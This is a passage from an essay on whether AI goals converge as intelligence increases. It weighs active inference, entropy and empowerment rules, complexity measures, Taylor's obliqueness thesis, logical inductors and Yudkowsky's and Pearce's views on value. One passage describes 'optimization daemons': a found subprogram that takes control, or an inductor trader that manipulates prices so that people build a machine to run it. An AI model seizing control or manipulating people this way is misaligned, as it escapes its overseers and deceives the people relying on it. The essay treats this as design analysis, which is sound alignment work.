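Friston and his co-authors write preferences in two ways, which would have different effects in an ontological crisis. The version above scores what the agent observes. Like AIXI's goal, it stays well defined whatever the agent learns about physics, but a good enough photograph of paperclips would satisfy it. The other version scores the predicted state of the outside world. An agent with this version wants real paperclips, but it has to restate its goal whenever it replaces its model, and the formula contains no rule for doing so.

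The best-known objection to the theory is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. A book review titled *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have a purpose besides reducing surprise. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains Friston's reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. A person's model includes regular food and water, so being shut in a dark room would be very surprising to them, even if the darkness was predictable. The room also offers almost no information, which makes staying there a worse choice under the formula for expected free energy.

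The reply works only because it lets different agents avoid surprise in different ways. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* likewise says that an agent's model may or may not treat dark rooms as its normal surroundings. So the theory doesn't give every agent the same absurd goal of staying in a dark room, and a bat, a person and a paperclip maximizer can all minimize free energy while wanting different things.

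### Preferences that change with experience

Active inference allows one kind of goal change that ordinary decision theory doesn't, because preferences are part of the agent's model, which the agent revises to fit its observations. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, some of the expectations that determine surprise are inborn, such as an aversion to dehydration, and others are shaped by experience.

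Suppose a paperclip maximizer expected to see a million paperclips a day but only ever saw ten. If it revised that expectation like any other belief, it would come to expect ten, and so to prefer ten. Agents in the same place might then develop similar preferences. But an agent in a paperclip factory and one in a desert would still want different things, and the difference would not come from how well either understood physics. An agent that wanted to protect its goal would also keep its expectation about paperclips fixed while it revised the rest of its model.

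The VERSES white paper predicts that groups of agents will come to share goals. It argues that an agent reduces surprise by making its world predictable, and that other agents are part of that world. Agents with similar models can predict one another more easily, so they will develop a common model as they interact, and this will lead to shared goals. The white paper cites simulations in which interacting agents came to share parts of their models.

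Its main illustration is a group of friends in a dark room with an elephant. One feels a trunk, another a leg and another a tail. They compare reports and soon agree that it is an elephant. This works because they share a language and the concept of an elephant. But agreeing on this doesn't give them the same goal, since one might still want to feed the elephant and another to sell it.

Friston and colleagues claim only that agents will come to share a model "or at least some factors" of one. The shared factors could include a language and a map but no preferences. Two chess players know the same rules and predict each other's moves but want opposite results. In the white paper, Friston and colleagues also warn about echo chambers and about outcomes like those between predators and prey. A lion that can predict exactly where a gazelle will run still wants to catch it. A paperclip maximizer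 could also make its world more predictable by getting rid of the other agents.

Still, this does predict that goals will change, and the prediction might come true for agents that have weak preferences and depend on one another for a long time. But the change would come from living together rather than from understanding the world, since two groups that never met could learn the same physics and settle on different shared goals.

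### Keeping as many futures open as possible

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) shows that expected free energy turns into a rule for maximizing entropy when an agent has no preferences and its observations are unambiguous. In 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a related rule as a theory of intelligence. In their theory, a causal entropic force pushes a system toward states from which more futures are possible:

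F = T∇S(X, τ)

S(X, τ) is the entropy of all the paths the system could take from state X during the next τ seconds. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes the entropy as a measure of how diverse an agent's future options are. For separate paths, it can be written as

S(X, τ) = −k Σ P(path | X) ln P(path | X)

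where k is a constant. If there are N equally likely paths, this is simply k ln N.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains the idea as assuming that every available future path is equally probable. The chance of moving to a state is then proportional to the number of paths that lead on from it. At a fork where the left branch leads to eight paths and the right branch to two, the system goes left 80% of the time.

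*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a simulation by Wissner-Gross and Freer in which a cart moved back and forth to keep a pole hinged to it upright, although nobody had given it that goal. An upright pole can go on to move in more ways than a fallen one. Other systems they simulated behaved in ways that resembled animals using tools.

These results show that a simple rule can produce behavior that looks intelligent, but not that nature follows the rule. A real pole on an unpowered cart falls over, whereas the simulated one stayed up because the programmers had added the causal entropic force. An agent that already has a different goal doesn't become subject to this force by learning about entropy.

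Critics also questioned the mathematics. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, said he had published the main relations ten years earlier, and called the claim about maximizing the diversity of future paths "only partially true". *Comment* (2013) argues that in many cases the force is zero. Suppose time passes in small steps and each step adds a random nudge of the same typical size everywhere. Each step then adds the same entropy wherever the system starts, so an upright pole and a fallen one have equal path entropy and nothing pushes the cart. Walls make no difference, because paths that bounce off them are mirror images of paths that don't. Defining entropy relative to some other process could produce a force in continuous time, but that definition depends on a function that Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify.

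Even with a fixed definition, the number of open futures depends on the agent's ontology. For example, one door might lead to five rooms and another to three rooms that each contain a crate the agent can leave on either side. An agent that ignores the crates would choose the first door, which offers five futures instead of three. If it later learned to count the crates' positions, it would find six futures behind the second door and switch. Noticing finer details could therefore reverse the agent's choice, so the goal of keeping futures open is no safer from an ontological crisis than many others.

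For most agents, keeping options open is only a convergent instrumental goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* predicts that a utility-maximizing AI will increase its own options and reduce those of its competitors. But the AI eventually has to use the options it has saved. A chess program whose only goal was to keep future moves available would avoid checkmating its opponent, since checkmate ends the game. A paperclip maximizer would keep its wire straight while deciding how to use it, but would eventually bend it into clips.

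### Control and variety

Empowerment is a related measure that counts only the futures an agent can choose between. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about its later observations:

empowerment = max I(actions; later observations)

where I is mutual information, measured in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Suppose a room has four doors, each leading to a different place. An agent there has two bits of empowerment, because log₂ 4 = 2. If it falls down a chute that drops it into one of eight rooms at random, its future has three bits of entropy, but its empowerment is zero because its choices make no difference. Someone who wanted freedom would choose the doors, while a system that maximized the entropy of its future would choose the chute.

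*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) compared agents based on empowerment, expected free energy and the maximum occupancy principle in small simulated worlds. An agent following the maximum occupancy principle tries to produce as wide a variety of actions and states as it can. The empowerment agent moved to where it had the most control and mostly stayed there. It and the free-energy agent used only part of the arena, while the maximum occupancy agent used much more.

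*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) repeated the comparison in a world where agents had to find food. The maximum occupancy agent explored widely until its energy fell below about 15 units, then went after food. The free-energy agent settled into a steady routine that saved energy and gave it reliable observations. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) tries to treat all three rules as ways of maximizing entropy within limits, but acknowledges that maximum occupancy is hard to fit in because it has no such limits. So even agents given no outside goal behave differently in the same world, depending on how their designers define an open future.

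The best case for convergence here concerns an agent that has lost its goal. Suppose an active-inference agent learns that nothing in its new model resembles what it wanted, and so prefers no state to any other. It will still try to gain information and keep its options open, because its formula favors both even without preferences. Any other agent of the same design will do the same, whatever it used to want. A plain utility maximizer in the same position would be indifferent between all its actions.

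This would be a shared direction of change caused by a discovery about the world. But the direction would come from the agent's design, which includes a fallback that the utility maximizer lacks. The change would also happen only if no trace of the old goal remained. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* notes that a free-energy agent stops varying its behavior as soon as its preferences are even slightly uneven. A missionary who still gave souls a one-in-a-million chance of existing would have slightly uneven preferences, and might keep baptizing people.

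### Complexity between order and noise

The idea that the universe is heading toward greater complexity is much older than these theories. The Jesuit paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought that evolution was leading to ever more complexity and consciousness. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second, and has traced its rise from galaxies to human societies. A human body scores several thousand times as high as the Sun, because the Sun is so heavy. But a two-kilogram electric kettle running at 2,000 watts scores about 70 times as high as a human brain. An agent that adopted this measure as a final goal would therefore rank a running kettle above a person, though the measure may still be useful for comparing stars with animals.

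Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, would be an even stranger goal. Random noise has no short description, so an agent that maximized Kolmogorov complexity would try to scramble everything. Tegmark's candidates for a physical goal include a measure of this kind, the number of bits needed to describe the universe.

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, looked for a measure closer to what people mean by "complex" or "interesting". They simulated cream mixing into coffee on a two-dimensional grid. They define "apparent complexity" as the Kolmogorov complexity of a blurred picture of the grid, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces it. When the cream is on top, a short program is enough. When the liquids are fully mixed, the exact position of every particle would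 take a very long description, but the blurred picture is an even brown and is easy to describe. The blurred picture is hardest to describe in between, when there are swirls.

| State of the cup | Kolmogorov complexity of the exact picture | Apparent complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Cream on top of coffee | Low | Low |
| Partly mixed | Higher | Highest |
| Fully mixed | Highest | Low |

They proved that apparent complexity never becomes large if the particles don't interact. In simulations with interacting particles, it rose to a peak comparable to the width of the cup, but they left a proof of this rise as an open problem.

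Apparent complexity depends on how much the observer blurs the picture. With no blurring, it is ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, and the fully mixed cup scores highest. If the observer blurs the whole cup into a single patch, every stage scores about the same. A powerful optimizer could also exploit the measure by filling the universe with random black and white squares, each just large enough to survive the blurring, which would score higher than any galaxy or rainforest. Logical depth, a measure from the computer scientist Charles Bennett of how long a short program takes to produce something, could exclude such noise. But an agent that maximized logical depth could run a pointless calculation for a billion years and keep the answer.

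The universe won't keep getting more complex forever, either. Aaronson and colleagues note that it had no complex structures at the Big Bang and will have none again after the last black holes evaporate and their particles disperse. Anyone who thinks minds should base their goals on how the universe develops would have to explain why they should choose the middle of its history rather than the end. A paperclip maximizer that learned about this future would have a reason to build its factories sooner, while there was still energy to run them.

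## Can goals shift with intelligence without meeting at one point?

Knowledge, free energy and complexity don't give every agent the same goal, but goals might still change as minds become more intelligent. Jessica Taylor, whose objection to de Blanc's translation method came up earlier, argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that they do change but don't all converge.

The names of the competing views come from geometry. Intelligence and goals would be orthogonal, like perpendicular axes on a graph, if a change in one made no difference to the other. Land described a diagonal instead, but Taylor couldn't find an exact statement of his view, so she wrote one. Her version, the diagonality thesis, is that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that diagonality and strong orthogonality are both false, and that agents don't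 divide neatly into values that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that converge on one answer.

She says little against diagonality because she expects few readers to accept it. Theories of ideal rationality specify how an agent should revise its beliefs and choose between gambles, but not what it should want or what probabilities it should start with for claims that no evidence could test. In the comments, she adds that something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible, and that anyone who makes a claim as strong as diagonality should justify it.

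Most of the essay is about strong orthogonality, which Taylor interprets as a claim about the length of computer programs:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant

If it were true, an engineer could write the two parts separately and join them with a few more lines of code, whatever the goal was.

### Paperclips at the wrong level of detail

In her argument from ontology, Taylor claims that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, so the utility functions they write in those ontologies will tend to differ from those of less intelligent agents. If an agent could translate its old utility function exactly into the new ontology, its preferences would stay the same. The argument therefore depends on her further claim that every known translation distorts the old goal.

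One of her examples of a warp is the change from Newton's mechanics to relativity. Relativity does away with Newton's single present moment for the whole universe, so a person walking toward the Andromeda galaxy and a person standing still disagree by about four days about what is happening there now. A maximizer that wanted as many paperclips as possible to exist at a certain moment would have to decide whose definition of that moment to use. It could instead add up the time each clip exists, as measured by a clock traveling with it. But then a clip on a ship moving at 87% of the speed of light would count for only half as much as a clip at rest, a trade-off that wasn't part of the old goal.

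The goal has changed, but it is still about paperclips. Different maximizers could also choose different replacements, and relativity gives no reason to want one over another.

Taylor also suggests that paperclips are most relevant to minds of roughly human intelligence and become less natural as intelligence increases. She is clearly right about simpler minds. As she says in the comments, animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty, and a mouse can't want paperclips either. Her claim about more intelligent minds is more doubtful. A chemist who understands proteins still uses the concept of soup, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives some reason to expect many everyday concepts to carry over to a better model. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips would need the concept of a paperclip constantly, even if it rarely needed it for anything else.

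### Goals that reuse the machinery

Goals may also take less code if they refer to something the mind already contains. Taylor's example is a mind that works by building algebraic structures and comparing them with the world. In that mind, a goal about such structures could take very little code.

Suppose a machine searches for mathematical proofs, and the definition of a proof takes 10,000 bits. Giving it the goal of finding as many proofs as possible might take only 20 more bits, enough to point to the definition it already has. Taylor's formula would count the definition twice. She concludes that some combinations of intelligence and goal are more natural than others, which would make them more common among programs written at random.

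This is a good objection to her formula, but perhaps not to strong orthogonality. Reusing code makes some agents shorter than the formula predicts, but it doesn't make the others any longer. A paperclip maximizer would still need only the code for intelligence, the code for its goal and something to connect them. In the Alignment Forum's version of the thesis, odd goals add no extra difficulty, which can be true even if other goals are easier. However, this defense works only if an engineer can write a general program for intelligence that accepts any goal as a separate input, and Taylor doubts that.

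A goal takes less description if it reuses machinery the mind already has, which could give goals a shared direction if all intelligent minds had some machinery in common. For example, they might all need a part that predicts observations, so goals about prediction would be short to describe in all of them. But "predict well" and "predict badly" would be almost equally short. A mind that already had a concept of a paperclip could also refer to it briefly, so a goal about paperclips would take less description too.

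### Treating like cases alike

Taylor's argument from symmetry is that thinking reveals hidden similarities between the things people value, and that people then adjust their values to fit. She lists several unintuitive claims that she thinks are more widely accepted among people who have thought about them, including that most people are far too cautious about bets.

Suppose someone would refuse a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100, however much money they had. If an extra dollar is never worth more to them than the one before, each refusal implies that a dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much to them once they are $210 richer. After 100 such steps, or $21,000, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. Hardly anyone values money that way, so many people who see the calculation decide to accept more bets.

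Another of her examples is the belief that people remain the same person because they keep the same atoms. This belief distinguishes between arrangements that physics treats as identical. A paperclip maximizer could make a similar mistake if it especially valued the clip containing one particular iron atom. Under quantum mechanics, it might have no way to specify which of two identical atoms was the special one.

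The two examples put different kinds of pressure on a goal. The iron atom illustrates an ontological crisis, because the distinction the agent cared about is missing from its new model. The cautious bettor has two conflicting preferences and has to give one up. Neither pressure applies to an agent that wants paperclips only in Ohio. Ohio is an arbitrary place to prefer, but it exists, and the preference conflicts with nothing else the agent wants. People often feel that they should drop such arbitrary restrictions, perhaps because they already care about being fair or having simple principles.

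Taylor's evidence about people is also weak. She cites no surveys, and people who spend years thinking about unusual moral arguments may have been unusual before they started. Even so, symmetry is the best candidate in her essay for a shared direction. If an agent that wanted paperclips only in Ohio and one that wanted them only on Tuesdays both dropped their restrictions, both would want paperclips everywhere and always. But an agent that wanted as few paperclips as possible could drop its restrictions too, and its goal would then oppose theirs everywhere.

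### Moving a preference into a belief

Taylor's claim that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs and values rests partly on the mathematical fact that different combinations of probabilities and utilities can explain the same choices.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer can dig for iron in the north or the south. The iron is equally likely to be in either place. If it is in the north, digging there yields enough for 10 million paperclips, and if it is in the south, digging there yields enough for 6 million. Digging in the wrong place yields nothing. Now imagine a second agent that gives the southern possibility twice as much weight but cares half as much about what happens if it is true:

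| | Probability of iron in the north | Probability of iron in the south | Utility of finding it in the north | Utility of finding it in the south | Expected utility of digging north | Expected utility of digging south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Second agent | 1/3 | 2/3 | 10 | 3 | 3.33 | 2 |

The second agent's expected utilities are both two-thirds of the first agent's, so both agents dig in the north. The same method works for any set of worlds and actions. Taylor argues that strong orthogonality is implausible for beliefs, since intelligence obviously affects what an agent believes. She thinks that if a change in beliefs can be offset by a change in values in this way, strong orthogonality is probably false for values too.

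Demski explains a more general version in *probability is real and value is complex*. He plots each event as an arrow, with its probability on one axis and its probability times its utility on the other. Rotating the whole plot, within limits, changes the probabilities and utilities but not the agent's choices. One commenter called this a cool mathematical trick and asked why it should be anything more. Another compared it to options pricing, where analysts can adjust the probabilities and then calculate as if investors didn't mind risk.

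The second agent isn't an ordinary paperclip maximizer, because it values a clip half as much if the iron turns out to be in the south. The trick fails if the goal must count every clip equally in every possible world, since only the first agent's probabilities then explain the choices. Demski acknowledges that some versions of decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, rule out his rotations, though he regards this as cheating. An engineer who wrote the goal, or who could inspect the agent's predictions separately, would also have more evidence than the agent's choices.

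The duality also doesn't show that values change. Suppose a survey gives a result that is three times as likely if the iron is in the south. Both agents will update their probabilities and dig there instead, but neither agent's utilities will change. An ideal reasoner could keep its starting probabilities and its goal forever and only add evidence. Taylor considers the argument from duality weaker than some of her others. She expects critics to say that evidence changes one part of an agent but not another, and she answers with a theory of reasoners that can't think of everything at once.

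### A market in mathematical statements

An ideal reasoner in ordinary probability theory knows every consequence of what it knows, so it can be unsure about a coin flip it hasn't seen, but not about the 87,653rd digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which Taylor co-authored, describes a program that can be unsure about both.

The program, called a logical inductor, works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the program's probability for the statement. A slow theorem prover keeps publishing new proofs. Roughly, the prices must not let any trader with an efficient strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the program priced "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every distant digit, a trader could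 keep making money by selling those shares. The price therefore has to fall to about 10 cents, long before anyone calculates the digits.

The same condition makes every price settle on a single value. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and repeat. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) sketch this argument in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. In the limit, the prices are also consistent with one another, so if one statement implies another, the second can't have a lower price than the first.

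However, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms. One example in standard set theory is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Taylor writes that beliefs about such statements can reach any probability in the limit, though Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limit can't be exactly 0 or 1. One inductor could therefore settle at 30% and another at 70%. Each would have to adjust its beliefs about related statements to match, so both would become more consistent without reaching the same answer.

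Taylor uses the inductor's beliefs about unprovable statements as a model of obliqueness. These beliefs don't converge on one point, so they aren't diagonal, but they change as the program computes more and finds connections, so they aren't orthogonal either. They are also hard to separate from the rest in advance, because it is hard to know which statements are unprovable.

To apply the model to goals, she imagines adding a symbol for utility to the inductor's language. Suppose the axioms say that ordinary paperclips have a utility of 1 but don't mention bent staples. The inductor will treat the value of a staple as one more unknown. If it learns that everything with a utility of 1 can hold paper, it may assign staples a higher utility, though another inductor might assign them a lower one.

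The model applies to goals that leave some cases open, but it gives no reason to expect drift in the cases a goal settles. If a program that always finishes defines the utility of an outcome, the theorem prover will eventually run the program and publish the result, and every inductor's price will converge on it. An ontological crisis creates open cases because the program was written for states of the old world model and can't accept states of the new one as input. The inductor's judgments about staples or carbon-14 diamonds might then drift, while its judgments about ordinary clips continue to agree with the old goal.

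A logical inductor also isn't an agent. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, and say that it doesn't make decisions. It treats utility as something to predict, so it has no goal to protect. A maximizer that used an inductor for its beliefs could still refuse to let the inductor reinterpret the word "paperclip".

Taylor's argument could weaken if someone found a reasoner that had the same good properties but started with fixed probabilities and only added evidence. She says this would make a fixed component resembling values more plausible, but reports that researchers at her former institute looked for such a reasoner without success.

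### Wei Dai's objections

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments. The first was that there might be a general method for moving from any ontology to another, and that finding one could solve many ethical problems at once. Taylor had written that she had studied the problem for a while and doubted it had a satisfactory solution, but Dai thought this was very weak evidence.

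She replied with the objection to translation described earlier, that any measure of warping is itself a preference. She also asked Dai to let her know if he found a solution.

Dai is right that a few researchers' failure to find a method shows little. Taylor's point about preferences is stronger, because it would apply even to a method that everyone agreed to use. But it also counts against diagonality, because if intelligence doesn't determine which distortions an agent should accept, two equally intelligent agents can accept different ones, and each can use its old goal to help decide.

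Dai's other objection was that alignment, the project of giving AIs the goals we want them to have, is as important as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values. Taylor disagreed, because she thinks people have less influence over the outcome than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and what they do influence will be an altered translation of their values. In her view, existing human values can't be aligned with a superintelligence, although people can still have preferences about modest increases in intelligence.

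How much this matters depends on how much of the starting goal survives. If two agents started with different goals and ended up with almost the same ones, it would hardly matter which agent people built. If their goals stayed far apart, Dai's objection would be correct even though both had changed. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, but she admits it's unclear what question she is guessing the answer to. A commenter suggested 60 degrees instead. Neither proposed a way to measure the angle, so these figures are intuitions and can't support a forecast.

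### Change, direction and what can exist

Taylor's arguments show more convincingly that goals can change with intelligence than where they go. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts her claim that beliefs and values don't separate cleanly, but calls it the weaker version of the paper's own view. It credits Land with the further claim that "the mess has a direction", toward more intelligence. Taylor's essay gives no reason to expect that direction, so the further claim needs the argument from competition.

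One of Taylor's arguments does include a tendency that all agents might share. Simple minds can't calculate expected utilities in a complicated world, so their preferences are often inconsistent. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it will have its original drink and three fewer pennies. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Taylor expects intelligent agents to avoid such losses, so their preferences should become more consistent. But consistent agents can still have opposite goals, such as wanting as many paperclips as possible or as few as possible.

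Taylor thinks this argument casts some doubt even on weak orthogonality, because an agent with very inconsistent preferences might never become highly intelligent. Defenders of the weak thesis already exclude goals that make no sense, so this extends that exception. A goal about souls is a harder case, because perhaps a highly intelligent agent with an accurate picture of the world could pursue it only by acting on a tiny chance that the picture is wrong.

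Her other doubt concerns what she calls optimization daemons. A program that searches through enormous numbers of smaller programs for ones that work well may find one that has its own aims and takes control. In a logical inductor, for example, a trader might manipulate prices so that people who relied on the market would build a machine to run it. Taylor thinks simple ways of separating beliefs from values tend to fail like this when they have enough computing power. Her examples come mainly from theorists looking for flaws in proposed designs, so they show only that those designs are unsafe.

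The commenter who guessed 60 degrees thought engineers could build defenses against daemons. He concluded that weak orthogonality survives for any consistent goal whose ontology closely matches reality. Taylor's own remark that paperclip maximizers seem possible supports this conclusion. An engineer who already knew the correct physics could define a paperclip in those terms, so the resulting agent would never have to translate its goal. An AI that learned physics after acquiring its goal would have to translate it, and Taylor's arguments give good reason to expect that doing so would change some of its judgments about what counts as a paperclip.

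## Would a natural goal be anything like a human one?

Even if Taylor is wrong and all goals move toward one endpoint, that endpoint might be worthless to humans. There is some hope that other minds with a deep understanding of the world might come to value pleasure, knowledge and beauty, as humans do. Yudkowsky has argued for years that this hope is mistaken.

### A long list and a short target

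In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. He would still welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he couldn't understand. His test is whether someone with very broad, cosmopolitan sympathies would find anything there to value. A universe of paperclips fails this test because nobody in it enjoys, discovers or chooses anything.

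Yudkowsky's case begins with the complexity of human values. In *Complexity of value*, he quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He argues against the idea that happiness is all we really want and that we value things like freedom only as a means to it. An AI with little power might promote happiness by giving people a bit more freedom, he says, but a powerful one would find a more effective method, such as making vast numbers of brains and setting them all to maximum happiness.

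Yudkowsky also offers a counting argument. Suppose a full description of what humans value takes 1,000 bytes. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length but only about 2⁷⁹²⁰ strings of 990 bytes or fewer, so at most about one in 10²⁴ of them can have a description even ten bytes shorter. (His figure, fewer than one in 1,024, fits a saving of ten bits rather than ten bytes.) A very short goal is therefore unlikely to specify everything on a long list of values.

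This argument applies to strings chosen at random, and human values aren't random. Yudkowsky grants that a fairly short program might find them by rerunning evolution until it produced a species like ours, although this would take an absurd amount of computing power and create and discard billions of intelligent species. A superintelligence that already had a concept of human flourishing could also refer to it in a few bits, as Ngo suggested. But it could refer to paperclips just as briefly, so a preference for short descriptions gives it no reason to choose flourishing over paperclips.

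Yudkowsky adds that value is fragile, meaning that a small error in describing it can ruin the result. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialing nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. *Value is Fragile* describes three minds that each lack one human value:

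- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants good feelings but doesn't care what they are about feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either.
- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

These losses aren't equally bad. The third would leave nothing that most people could care about, but the first would leave an endless pleasant experience, which seems better than paperclips. Yudkowsky claims only that more than one such loss would be ruinous, not that every loss would. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, questions in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* whether small errors would do as much damage as is assumed in the usual argument. One wrong digit makes a phone number useless, but a photograph missing a tenth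 of its pixels is still easy to recognize. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that humans also differ from one another, so even a future based on human morals might horrify him, though he would prefer it to a galaxy of paperclips.

The dispute about fragility matters most for an AI that people have tried to give human values. A goal that minds reached through simplification or competition would probably lack nearly everything on Frankena's list, and that would be bad even if value isn't fragile.

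Minds with a history like ours might share more of the list. In the comments, Yudkowsky guessed that an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, because evolution can easily hit upon learning by reward. He gave it a medium chance of having a human kind of boredom and a low chance of having a sense of humor. He gave a paperclip maximizer that began as self-improving code a medium chance of having something like pleasure and pain, and a low chance of having each of the other two. These are guesses, but in them he attributes any resemblance to how a mind came about, not to how much it understands.

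### Could a mind understand agony and not care?

The philosopher David Pearce thinks understanding matters, at least for pleasure and pain. *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (Pearce, 2020) defines a full-spectrum superintelligence as one that has mastered both the formal and the subjective properties of mind. It would know which nerves fire when a person burns a hand and what the burn feels like.

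Pearce treats valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, much like a natural kind. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his forum posts, he says that nobody enjoys uncontrollable panic. Masochists look like an exception to the rule that pain is bad, but he explains that their rituals release the body's own opioids, and that they would stop having fun if a drug blocked these. His argument can be set out in four premises:

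1. Agony is disturbing in itself, even when it carries no useful signal.
2. A mind fully understands agony only if it represents what agony is like, including this disturbing quality.
3. A mind that represents this quality accurately will want the agony to stop.
4. A full-spectrum superintelligence understands everyone's agony this way and doesn't favor its own point of view.

It follows that such a mind would want to stop everyone's agony. To support the fourth premise, Pearce argues that evolution gave each of us the illusion of being the center of the universe. He imagines a slaveholder who ignores her slaves' wish to be free because she can't feel it, although it is stronger than her own wish for comfort. He compares her to someone who spends her pension early because she can't yet feel what she will want when she is old.

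Pearce admits that a superintelligence with no feelings might turn everyone into paperclips. But in a debate with Yudkowsky on LessWrong, he argued that if this machine discovered consciousness, it would have learned something momentous about what the world contains, and asked how its goal could stay the same. This discovery is supposed to push every goal in the same direction, unlike discoveries about atoms or spacetime.

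Yudkowsky replied that the machine could know exactly how human brains represent happiness, how much people want it, and why they write papers about how compelling it feels. Nothing people did would surprise it, yet it could still want only paperclips. He added that if nobody could understand a value without sharing it, Pearce couldn't understand a conscious paperclip maximizer without wanting to make paperclips himself. Another participant suggested that a detailed enough simulation of a suffering person would itself suffer, so part of the machine would feel pain. But that part would change the machine's actions only if it had some control over the machine's plans.

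Some of Pearce's own evidence counts against his third premise. He told Yudkowsky that heroin reportedly produces pure bliss without desire, and that scientists can produce either pleasure or desire without the other by acting on different brain systems. If so, a mind might feel bliss without being moved to pursue it. Yudkowsky answered that people want heroin again once it wears off. But human brains connect remembered pleasure to later choices, and an engineer could build a mind without that connection.

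The disagreement is over what "understand" means. If it means the ability to predict and explain, the third premise needs evidence that Pearce doesn't have. If full understanding includes being moved, the premise is true by definition, but a paperclip maximizer could lack that kind of understanding and still make paperclips just as well.

Pearce's argument works better for minds that already feel pleasure and pain. He thinks the first superintelligences will most likely be our descendants, who will have edited their genes and minds, and he finds convergence more credible for them. They would start by caring about their own feelings, and would need only the fourth premise to care about everyone's. Even then, someone can know that she isn't the center of the universe and still care most about her own children.

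Pearce (2019) does not promise that humans would like what a full-spectrum superintelligence does. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he says that such a mind would be no more likely to favor humans than to favor Aryans. He finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to continue in our present form.

### Pleasure as the nature of goodness

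Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, argues that pleasure is the only good thing. He begins by asking which of our ways of forming moral beliefs we can trust:

1. A way of forming beliefs is reliable to the extent that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Introspection is a reliable way of learning what our experiences are like, and it leads us to believe that pleasure is good.
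3. No other independent way of forming moral beliefs is reliable.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. He defends the second premise by pointing out that we learn by introspection that sounds have volume, and nobody doubts it. Trusting introspection about goodness is like Galileo trusting a telescope that worked on Earth when he pointed it at the sky. He defends the third by noting that many cultures have approved of genocide, so the processes that produce most moral beliefs must often produce false ones. Evolution also favored beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they were true.

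Sinhababu then suggests that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, just as water and H₂O are. "Good" would work like Putnam's "water", a word people used for thousands of years before anyone knew it referred to H₂O.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks arguments of this type fail. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, he says their defenders compare the goodness of pleasure to the redness of an experience of red, which we seem to know directly because it is just as it seems. But if goodness is something more than the pleasant feeling, a person could be right about the feeling and still be wrong about the goodness. Sinhababu avoids this problem by treating the two as identical, but his opponents can then say that introspection reveals only the feeling and that calling it good is a further judgment. Some people also examine their own pleasure without concluding that it is good.

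Even if Sinhababu is right, a paperclip maximizer that accepted his argument would have no reason to stop making paperclips, because in his view a moral belief alone can't motivate anyone. He points out that people eat meat while believing it is wrong. Programs that tried to make gay people heterosexual also failed, even when the participants thought heterosexuality was morally better.

Sinhababu's other argument for hedonism, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, doesn't fill this gap. He defines the good as what *should* please every possible moral perceiver, which he explicitly distinguishes from what does please them. "Should" here means that the feeling would be accurate. When you take pleasure in hoping that a friend will be happy, your feeling resembles hers, much as an accurate portrait resembles its subject. If a maximizer felt delight only at paperclips, its delight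 would be inaccurate, but it could make them just as well. A maximizer that felt nothing wouldn't even be inaccurate, since Sinhababu counts only beings with pleasant or unpleasant feelings as moral perceivers.

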